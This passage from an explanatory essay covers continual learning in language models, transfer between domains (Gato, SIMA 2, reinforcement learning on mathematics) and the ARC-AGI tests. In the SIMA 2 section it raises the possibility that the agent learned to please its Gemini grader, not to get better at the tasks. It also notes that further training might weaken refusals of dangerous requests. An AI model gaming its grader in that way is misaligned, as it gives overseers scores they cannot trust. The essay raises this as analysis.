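Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope at two sizes. The version with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of text, averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. The multi-speed blocks seem to account for only a small part of the lead over the transformer, since removing them in a separate test lowered Hope's average from 58.1% to 57.3%.

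They matter more when a model has to learn several things in a row. Behrouz and colleagues tested this by converting two existing Llama 3 models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights, making their feedforward blocks adjustable and training them on another 15 billion tokens. The models had to learn new categories of text, such as types of banking query, without confusing them with earlier ones. Hope did better than elastic weight consolidation, in-context learning and a system with a separate learner.

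In another test, the models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English from material in context. An ordinary model, using in-context learning alone, lost nearly all the benefit when it learned one language after the other. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well after learning both as the ordinary model did after learning each separately. The comparison is fair in that the ordinary model had received the same 15 billion tokens of extra training. But it was a fairly small model from 2024, and a newer one that handles long contexts better might have lost less.

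Hope is much weaker at recalling exact details. The table shows how often each model found information hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. The Titans and Hope models tested here had no attention, while Hope-Attention combines ordinary attention with the multi-speed blocks.

| Hidden information | Transformer | Hope-Attention | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass-key | 79.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
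| A number | 94.2% | 94.4% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| A long identification code | 40.8% | 42.4% | 21.2% | 24.8% |
| One of several labelled items | 61.4% | 60.8% | 8.2% | 14.8% |

Except on the pass-key task, the models with attention did much better, and the multi-speed blocks made little difference. A transformer keeps a separate record of every token in its window, whereas Hope compresses the text into a fixed number of weights. Compression becomes more useful when the text is too long to keep in full. On BABILong, which requires combining facts scattered through a long document, Hope still did well at 10 million tokens, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini failed at around 128,000 to 256,000. But Hope had received special training for the task and the OpenAI models hadn't. Behrouz and colleagues warn that small models such as Hope can do much worse without such training.

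"Nested Learning" doesn't claim to have solved catastrophic forgetting. It argues that a network with limited capacity has to lose some old information to make room for new information. Hope, the paper's model, could remember a conversation the next day only if the operator saved the changed weights, and in one version of the design the faster blocks would still regularly return to their starting values.

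### Successors in 2026

At token 8,000 in the example above, all three multi-speed blocks change together, so none keeps an untouched copy of the older material. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper by two of Hope's designers, tries to correct this weakness by giving the model periods of "sleep", in which it receives little or no input. Before a faster block changes, the model activates some unused weights in a slower one and trains them to reproduce what the faster block has learned. The old weights stay as they were, and the new ones provide extra capacity.

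In a second phase, which the paper calls dreaming, the model generates its own practice material and trains on it. ChatGPT's background process is also called dreaming, but it only writes notes. The sleep design did well in tests of learning facts, learning from a few examples, understanding long texts and learning continually. Running it for years would be harder than running it for one experiment, because the model keeps adding weights and so becomes more expensive to run.

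Other researchers have tried parts of the Google designs. *Proteus* (2026) activates memory gradually as a text gets longer, which made both Titans and Hope-Attention more reliable on long inputs. On its ordinary language tests, Hope-Attention was half a percentage point ahead of Titans in one set of runs and level with it in the other. This is further evidence that the multi-speed blocks add little to general ability.

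*VisionHOPE* (2026) applies the self-modifying part of Hope to images and explains why the multi-speed blocks are harder to transfer. In text, each new token gives the correct answer for the model's last prediction. An image has no such sequence, so the designers would have to invent another signal for the blocks to learn from. A method that works on a technician's written log might therefore not work on images from a camera above the line.

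Some newer methods don't require a special architecture. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes one called In-Place TTT, which temporarily changes existing weights in a model's feedforward blocks as the model processes input.

### Deployed models that change their weights

A few commercial products do update their weights after release. Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* discusses one of them, Tab, a model from the software company Cursor that suggests a programmer's next piece of code. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and then updates the model once from the whole batch. Averaging over so many people makes one unusual example less likely to damage the model.

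But the model learns what suits Cursor's users in general, and no programmer can teach it something privately. Javed complained that he didn't want to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what the model should learn. Manufacturers can also buy image recognition software that keeps learning. According to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026), the German company MVTec has added a feature that adapts its models to changes in production. But these systems are narrow, and the best-known general assistants still rely on notes to learn about individual users.

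### Sutton's case for learning in the weights

Sutton helped found the field of reinforcement learning, and he and his former student Javed recently started a company called Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. Sutton thinks "continual learning" is an odd phrase because "all learning is continual". He argues that the world is far more complex than any mind or simulator, so an agent's knowledge can only be a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in. A model that stops learning at release therefore lacks something essential, in his view, however much it learned in training. He estimates that language models amount to 20% or a quarter of intelligence.

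Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His cure gives every weight its own step size, which the system learns from experience. If $w$ in the jam predictor had a step size one hundredth that of $v$, training on the new line would end at about $w = 2.03$ and $v = 2.97$, and the prediction for the old line would hardly change. He would combine this with continual backpropagation, so that the network also keeps producing new units.

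The difficult part is learning the right step sizes. Javed says they can't simply add these algorithms to an existing language model, because the model would have to learn how to learn from the start of its training. He also expects performance to get worse before it gets better, which would make large companies reluctant to try. Sutton hopes to get the methods working together over the next couple of years. Dohare and colleagues have shown that continual backpropagation preserves plasticity, but nobody has yet shown that the full combination prevents forgetting in a large model, so calling the problem "curable" is a prediction.

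The opposing view is that the weights should contain the skills everyone needs, while notes and context supply what is specific to a user or job. Sonya Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, suggested this to Sutton and Javed, and it resembles Reece's view of Codex's notes. One advantage of this approach is that it already works. In Epoch AI's board game test, the newest models improved almost as much as people did, without changes to their weights.

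Javed replied with the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years some learn to do it again by watching their feet. This is a good argument that some learning can't be reduced to notes, because a patient could read "watch your feet" on the first day and still need years of practice. However, language models start with a very wide range of skills, so a written reminder may be enough for much of the work people give them. Notes are most likely to fail where a job requires a skill that the model never acquired in training, or one that it must rebuild because the old skill no longer works.

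### Cost, privacy and testing

A company can load one copy of a fixed model's weights and use it to answer many people at once. If a model had a trillion weights of one byte each, a personal copy would take up 1 terabyte, and copies for a million users would take up a million terabytes. Personal adapters one thousandth of that size would need only 1,000 terabytes in total, but they would have less room for new knowledge. Learning also adds computation to each conversation, since training on a token typically takes about three times as much computation as reading it.

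Updating a shared model would avoid copies but create a privacy problem. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, and *Titans* mentions this as a reason for caution about storing the past in weights. If a shared model learned from the conversation about Leo's peanut allergy, it might reveal the allergy to a stranger. His mother couldn't remove this information as easily as she can delete a note, because no single weight contains it. To be sure of removing it, the company might have to return to an earlier version of the model and repeat all the later training without her data. Replay makes this harder because it keeps and reuses old examples.

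Any change to the weights can also make earlier test results out of date. Retesting only the subject of an update wouldn't be enough, because training can affect other abilities, as it did in the model that became worse at mathematics after training on trivia. Training on something harmless could weaken a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests. Batch updates like Cursor's are easier to manage, because the company can test each new version before releasing it. If a million personal models changed after every conversation, a company could test only a small sample of them.

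Sutton recognises a version of this problem. He says a language model's knowledge stays correct because people check it during training and then freeze it. A model that never stopped learning would need another way to keep its knowledge accurate and consistent, and he says Oak Lab's biggest ambition is to build a mind that can do this for itself.

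## One system for many domains, from AlphaZero to generalist agents

A system that never forgot anything might still have to learn each new task from scratch. People call AI systems general for three different reasons. An algorithm may work in many domains but need a new network for each. A single network may handle many domains with one set of weights. Or a network may do better in one domain because of what it learned in another, which is called transfer. Only transfer rules out learning every task from scratch. The bottling technician showed transfer when her experience with dairy pumps helped her with the new filling unit.

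DeepMind, now part of Google DeepMind, had one algorithm that could learn several board games by 2017 and one network that could perform hundreds of tasks by 2022. Transfer has been harder to demonstrate, and much of the best evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

### How to measure transfer

A high score in a new domain doesn't prove transfer, because the system might have learned that domain just as well without its earlier training. The simplest measure compares two learners that get the same training on the new task:

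$$\text{transfer} = \text{score with earlier training} - \text{score without it}.$$

Suppose two trainees each spend a week on the filling unit and then try to diagnose 20 faults. The one who has worked on dairy pumps gets 13 right and the one who hasn't gets 8, so transfer is 65% − 40% = 25 percentage points. A third trainee comes from a plant where the valves open the other way, and his old habits reduce his score to 5. His transfer is 25% − 40% = −15 points, which researchers call negative transfer. The comparison is better controlled with neural networks than with people, because researchers can train two copies of a network that differ only in their earlier training.

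### AlphaZero's separate networks

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The weights start out random, so the first estimates are uninformative.

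Before each move, AlphaZero runs a tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game. The search favours moves that the network rates highly or that it hasn't tried much. Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. In 100 simulations, A usually leads to a bad position a few moves later, so the search tries A only 20 times, B 75 times and C 5 times. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards 20%, 75% and 5%, and its estimate of the game's outcome towards the actual result. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. AlphaZero plays both sides, so its opponent is always as strong as it is.

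In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. It also beat the champion shogi program, Elmo, in 90 games out of 100. Silver and colleagues used almost identical settings for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights. Nothing learned in chess therefore carried over to shogi, although the games have a lot in common.

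### Systems that learn the rules for themselves

AlphaZero needed the rules to simulate what would happen after a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network converts the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts good moves and the likely result from any hidden state. The tree search chains these predictions to look several moves ahead without consulting the rules.

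The hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of rewards, results and good moves, so the model can ignore everything else, even details needed to redraw the screen. This saves effort, but it may also make the model hard to reuse when the aim changes, for example to surviving in Frostbite with as few points as possible.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and outscored the previous best system on 42 of 57 Atari video games. It used 20 billion frames of experience for each Atari game, or more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. Like AlphaZero, it used separate weights for each game.

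*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3, which took this kind of generality further. An expert usually has to adjust an algorithm's learning settings for each new kind of task, but DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from video games to simulated robots. Like the machine that LeCun sketched, it has a world model, a critic and an actor. The actor trains on short sequences of events that the world model generates.

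One obstacle to fixed settings is that rewards can differ enormously in size. A program tuned for a game that pays 1 point for success may become unstable in a game that pays 10,000. DreamerV3 reduces the difference by predicting a compressed version of each number:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1).$$

This turns 1 into about 0.7 and 10,000 into about 9.2.

DreamerV3 also learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. This requires a chain of 12 items, each needed for later ones. It succeeded in all ten training runs, though with simplified controls for crafting and breaking blocks. Each run lasted 100 million steps, or nearly 1,400 hours of play. That experience didn't help with other tasks, because each task started with a new network. Hafner and colleagues suggest a single world model for many domains as future work.

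### Gato's 604 tasks

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained one network, Gato, on 604 tasks. They converted text, images, button presses and robot joint movements into tokens, so Gato could learn from all of them the way a language model learns from text. It learned mainly by imitating recordings of specialist agents. On more than 450 of the tasks, it scored at least halfway from random play to the specialist's level.

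Sharing weights among so many tasks probably hurt Gato's performance. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, and they think a larger version might do better.

"A Generalist Agent" tested transfer by withholding four tasks from a smaller version of Gato and then training it on a few demonstrations of each. The paper compared this model with networks that had previously been trained only on similar tasks, only on images and text, or not at all.

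| Withheld task | Most useful earlier training | Effect of images and text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole attached to a cart | All the data | None |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | All the data, by a small margin | Negative |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Similar tasks were enough | Positive |
| Boxing on Atari | None, since starting from scratch worked best | Negative |

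Reed and colleagues suggest that images and captions helped with the apple task because its 3D world looks fairly natural, and that boxing looks too different from the training data for that data to help. Gato had trained on many other Atari games, so if they are right, a task's appearance mattered more than whether it was a game.

Gato's largest gain was on a real robot arm. In its training data, the arm had only stacked red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch succeeded in 0.5%. That difference of 59.5 percentage points is a simple measure of transfer, but the arm and the movements were the same as before, and Gato had also trained on simulated demonstrations of the new task. The result shows that Gato could reuse a skill for a close variant of an old task, which is much easier than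 reusing it in a new domain.

Later work suggests that the order of training matters too. In *SEAgent* (2025), an agent trained on several computer programs at once did worse than specialist agents trained on one program each. A single agent that first imitated the specialists and then practised on all the programs did better than the specialists. Transfer between programs might explain the improvement, but so might the generalist's extra practice.

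### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

Language models are trained on text about nearly every subject, so researchers can't easily find a subject that is new to a model. They can instead train a model further in one subject and measure how its scores in others change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, in different ways on about 47,000 problems.

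One copy was trained by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and the training program made the ones with correct answers more likely.

| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
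| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods made the model much better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised its coding score by 10.9 points, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 7.8 points and made the model much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared more than 20 existing models.

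This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model could already write, so it changes the model less. When asked to write a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement learning ranked only 14 tokens differently from the original. The fine-tuned copy ranked 158 differently, many of them words like "Wait" and "Hmm" that suit a long mathematical solution but not an email.

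To summarise transfer in one number, Huan and colleagues calculate the relative gain on each test, $(\text{new} - \text{old})/\text{old}$, and average it within each group of tests. Their transferability index is

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain outside mathematics}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100\%.$$

With reinforcement learning, the average relative gain was 176% in mathematics and 52% on tests that don't require much reasoning, so the index for those tests is 29%. With supervised fine-tuning, the index is −41%.

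The index is much less reliable for the other reasoning tests, which cover science, coding, planning and medicine. Calculating it from the published scores gives about 84% for reinforcement learning and 86% for supervised fine-tuning, although the paper lists 79.6% and 68.6%. Nearly all of the gain comes from planning, where a rise from 10.7 to 65.4 counts as 511%. Without the planning test, the index falls to 15% for reinforcement learning and roughly zero for supervised fine-tuning. Untrained base models often fail to give answers in the required form, so some of the improvement in planning may just be better formatting.

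### Why the same training helps one model and harms another

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen and Google's Gemma 3. Reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tests one model improved and the other got worse. The effect of reinforcement learning in mathematics on other abilities therefore depends at least partly on the model.

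Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model prefers, and that these preferences spread to similar problems. In a simplified version of their theory, a trained model uses only the strategies that training favoured, in the same proportions as before. If it carries out every strategy correctly, its chance of success on a new problem is

$$P_{\text{after}} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{strategy is favoured and works})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{strategy is favoured})}.$$

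The same training can cause positive or negative transfer, depending on what a new problem requires and what the model tended to do before. Suppose a model tries algebra on 30% of its attempts at a new problem, exhaustive search on 50% and estimation on 20%. Training on mathematics favours algebra and estimation, so the model now uses algebra 60% of the time, estimation 40%, and exhaustive search never. Its success rate doubles from 30% to 60% if only algebra solves the problem, but falls from 50% to zero if only exhaustive search does.

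The theory doesn't require the model to learn new strategies, and most of the evidence suggests it mainly chooses among old ones. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, Qwen used an average of 3.24 strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. But 12.7% of its answers after training used a strategy missing from its original 16 answers to the same question. Some of those strategies may have been rare rather than new. If the original model used a strategy 3% of the time, a set of 16 answers would miss it about 61% of the time.

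Rare strategies can still be valuable. On the BoxNet puzzle, training on mathematics raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%. With 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, the share it solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. But on most of the mathematics tests, the trained model did better on a single attempt and solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts.

### What carries over from code and other subjects

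Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four improved its mathematics. Science improved somewhat after training on other domains, but logic and puzzles each hardly improved without training on that domain.

If a model's mathematics score improves whatever subject it practises, the improvement is weak evidence that it learned something specific from that subject. A likely explanation is that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and any practice in reasoning helped it use what it knew.

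An improvement can also come from the teacher. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes a method in which a student model writes answers and learns from a teacher model's corrections. Practice on code or science questions generally improved the students' mathematics, even though they saw no mathematics questions. But changing the teacher made more difference than changing the subject. The students apparently picked up the teacher's mathematical ability through questions on other subjects.

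AI companies include a lot of code in training partly because many researchers believe that it improves reasoning in general. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tested this with 10 trillion training tokens, separating pure programs from text that mixes code with explanation. Pure programs made models much better at programming but tended to make them worse at difficult mathematics. The mixed text, and similar mixtures of mathematics and explanation, better accounted for the reasoning gains that people had attributed to code.

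A model can even fail to transfer a method between two versions of the same problem. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems written either as code or in ordinary language. After training on code, the model solved 58.5% of the problems in code but only 24.0% of those in ordinary language, compared with 40.5% after training on ordinary language. A person who could solve only one version would seem to have memorised a procedure without understanding it, but this model had only 1.5 billion weights and was trained for only 20 steps.

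The best evidence for a reusable skill comes from *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026). Its models practised solving mathematics problems over several turns with hints from a teacher, and then tried coding problems with feedback from software tests. They did no better than before on the first attempt, but those trained by reinforcement learning improved notably more over several turns. Extra knowledge of programming can't easily explain the gain, because it should have helped on the first attempt too. The models seem to have become better at using feedback, whatever the subject.

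Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Larger models may transfer more, but readers can't tell whether they do from companies' published scores without a comparison model that lacked the earlier training.

### SIMA 2 in games it had never played

SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini that plays 3D video games. It sees only the screen, acts through a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions such as "gather wood". In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained it first on recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning, using seven commercial games and three research environments. The games researcher Julian Togelius called playing in real time from images alone "hard mode", according to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

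The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in two games that it hadn't trained on, Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, did so in only two. SIMA 1 had also trained on several games but had no large language model, so general knowledge from Gemini probably accounts for much of the improvement.

That knowledge wasn't enough by itself. In the ten environments that SIMA 2 trained on, it came close to experienced human players, while the same small Gemini model without game training succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and a larger one on 7.0%. Gemini apparently had information about what a campfire is and what an axe is for, but it needed training on other games to walk up to a tree and chop it down. Gemini's score in Minecraft and ASKA without game training would show directly how much the other games helped,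 but that comparison is missing.

People who had never played these games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team says SIMA 2's results approach those of these beginners. But the team had to use only people's first attempts, because after two or three tasks the players had learned too much to count as beginners.

Learning to play games also caused negative transfer. SIMA 2 scored 15.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test, 19.5% lower on a science test and 8.4% lower on a coding test. The SIMA Team calls these losses minor, but a drop of almost a fifth in the science score seems substantial, especially since the team had mixed the game recordings with the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on to prevent forgetting.

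In another experiment, SIMA 2 practised in realistic city scenes generated by Genie 3, a Google model that creates interactive worlds. Its scores then rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. For example, looking for a lollipop in a candy store seems to have helped it find a red mushroom outdoors. A Gemini model both provided the rewards during practice and graded the test, so the higher scores may partly reflect SIMA 2 learning to do what Gemini scores highly rather than getting better at the tasks.

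Google DeepMind hasn't announced a successor to SIMA 2. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (August 2026) still presented it as the current agent and described plans for research in EVE Online, a space game that has run continuously since 2003. They chose the game partly because it requires long-term memory and learning new things without forgetting old ones. SIMA 2 can apply its skills to a new game, but it remembers only what it has done recently, so it retains little from playing unless someone trains it again.

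### Familiar material and reusable skills

A sceptic could say that none of this is real generalisation, and that broad training data just leaves less that a model hasn't seen. Gemini's training data must have included a great deal about Minecraft. Gato's training didn't help it with boxing, which looked unfamiliar, and the small model that learned mathematics in code struggled when the same kind of problem appeared in words. On this view, a generalist is a large collection of narrow skills, and it will fail at any task that needs a skill it lacks.

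This explains many of the results, but not all. Written descriptions of Minecraft don't contain the mouse movements needed to play it, and Gemini could hardly play any game before practising. ASKA went on sale in 2024, so Gemini had probably read much less about it, yet SIMA 2 could do more there than open a map or pick up a nearby object. The models that learned to use feedback in mathematics also became better at using it in coding, which familiarity with the test doesn't easily explain.

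People also depend on familiar parts when they learn something new. The technician's insight about the valves came from dairy pumps, but it was still a real insight. People and current systems differ in how far a new task can be from what they already know. Current systems can reuse a skill when a new task calls for the same movement or strategy, but whether two tasks share a subject doesn't reliably predict whether they will. Further training can also damage abilities that seem unrelated to it. Tests with rules that nobody has seen before, such as the ARC-AGI games, make it harder for a system to rely on familiar material.

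## Unfamiliar puzzles and games in the ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles and games whose rules the test-taker has to work out. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence because a system may have needed an enormous amount of training to acquire that skill. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on the newest version, ARC-AGI-3. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only 70.3% with software that kept less of its earlier thinking, so the scores depend heavily on how much of a game a model can remember as it plays.

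### Why Chollet measures learning instead of skill

A developer can make a system more skilful without making it better at learning, either by writing knowledge into the program, such as a library of chess openings, or by giving it more practice. MuZero had more than ten years of play for each Atari game, and DeepMind could have given it twenty with a larger budget. Chollet argues that a developer with unlimited knowledge or data can give a system almost any level of skill, so the final score doesn't measure how well the system would cope with something new.

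He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

$$\text{intelligence} \propto \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

Generalisation difficulty is higher when a task requires going further beyond the examples. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000. They would score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent.

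Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do the job, and no general method finds those programs. The ARC-AGI tests approximate the idea by keeping the denominator small. They give very few examples and require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist and a basic grasp of geometry.

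However, the tests can't control how systems were trained beforehand. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the competition rules limited the computing power for solving the puzzles but not for training, and that some entrants had trained their systems on many artificially generated puzzles. Chollet's formula would count that training as experience, but a test score doesn't account for it.

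### A grid puzzle and how programs solve it

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the input grid into the output grid, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new input. Suppose the first input has a row of three blue cells near the top and a single blue cell near the bottom. In the output, the row is red and the single cell is gone. The rule could be to turn the top shape, the straight line or the largest shape red and remove the other shape.

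The second input has a column of two blue cells at the top and an L of four at the bottom, and the output contains only the L, in red. The rule therefore can't be to keep the top shape or the straight line. The test input has a square of four cells, a T of five and a row of three, so the correct answer is a red T in the same place on an otherwise empty grid.

The first programs to do well on such puzzles used brute force. With a library of 100 operations, such as "find the shapes", "keep the largest" and "recolour", there are a million possible three-step programs, and a computer can check them all against the examples. A brute-force search won the first competition, in 2020, with a score of about 20%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute force, so nearly half of the puzzles may have tested computing power more than abstract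 reasoning.

In a comment that Willison (2024) reposted, Chollet wrote that language models took four years to get from 0% on the test, with GPT-3, to 5%, with GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. People spend an average of about 300 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The best commercial model had reached 37.6% by December 2025, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, and GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026. Entries to the annual competition must run offline on limited hardware, and the 2025 winner scored only 24%. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen had won the first Grand Prize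 with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles. The prize required 85%, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, counted four teams above that score.

Some of this progress probably came from extensive training on similar puzzles, as Chollet described. A company can have a model generate millions of new puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it believes this has happened with the leading models, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of integers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or the code, so the model must have learned it in training.

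### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter. The prompt for AI models is very short: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning.

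In ARC Prize's game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both effects, notice the pattern in the top left corner, and work out that the aim is to reproduce it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

ARC Prize set up a studio to make the games. Its designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". To check that two games were different, they asked whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. They also required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in the tutorials.

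Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for the competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. These differences are meant to keep models from scoring well through the kind of training that weakened the earlier tests, but a company could still train a model on many games in the same format.

### How people did

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, each in a 90-minute session. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and could try each game only once. They received between $115 and $140 for the session and $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two out of about ten people finished it.

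ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least one person could solve each game, not that a typical person could. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. All ten players who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

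### Squared efficiency and the complaints about it

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes. If people need $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that completes a level in 100 actions where people take 10 scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. Thinking and other internal steps don't count as actions. In ARC Prize's own tests, the model wouldn't get the 1%, because the testers save money by stopping it after five times the human number of actions, which is 50 here. The lowest possible score for a completed level in those tests is therefore about 4%.

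Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the levels have weights from 1 to 6, which add up to 21. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. One that finishes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%. It is debatable whether the second model has learned less, but the rule follows from Chollet's definition, which is based on how quickly a system learns and not just whether it succeeds.

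At the launch in March, $h$ was the number of actions taken by the second-best of about ten players. Critics objected that an AI as good as an ordinary person would score far below 100%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained that a model also got no extra credit for taking fewer actions than $h$, so it couldn't make up for a bad result on one level with a very good result on another.

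ARC Prize soon changed both rules. It had found a level where an unlucky early choice could make a low action count impossible, so one fast human run might reflect luck more than reasoning. The median player replaced the second-best player as the baseline, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%. If the second-best player took 10 actions, the median player 15 and the model 20, the model's score for that level would rise from 25% to 56%. ARC Prize reported that the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, but models that finish most levels have more to gain than the March models, which finished hardly any.

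The new baseline is still demanding, because the median covers only people who completed the level. Two of 12 players completed the last level of one public game. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Counting only actions also leaves out the cost of a system's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but its best run in September cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

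### What went wrong in the spring

Models scored between 0% and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. To find out why, ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of two slightly newer models and published the findings in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The most common failure was to identify an effect without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two into a plan for copying the pattern.

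The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played one as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted its moves on actions that only made sense in Breakout. Gato showed the same negative transfer in boxing, but GPT-5.5 could name the game it had confused with the new one.

Even winning a level could be misleading. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets. Similarly, if the bottling technician replaced a part and the jams happened to stop, she could wrongly conclude that the part had caused them.

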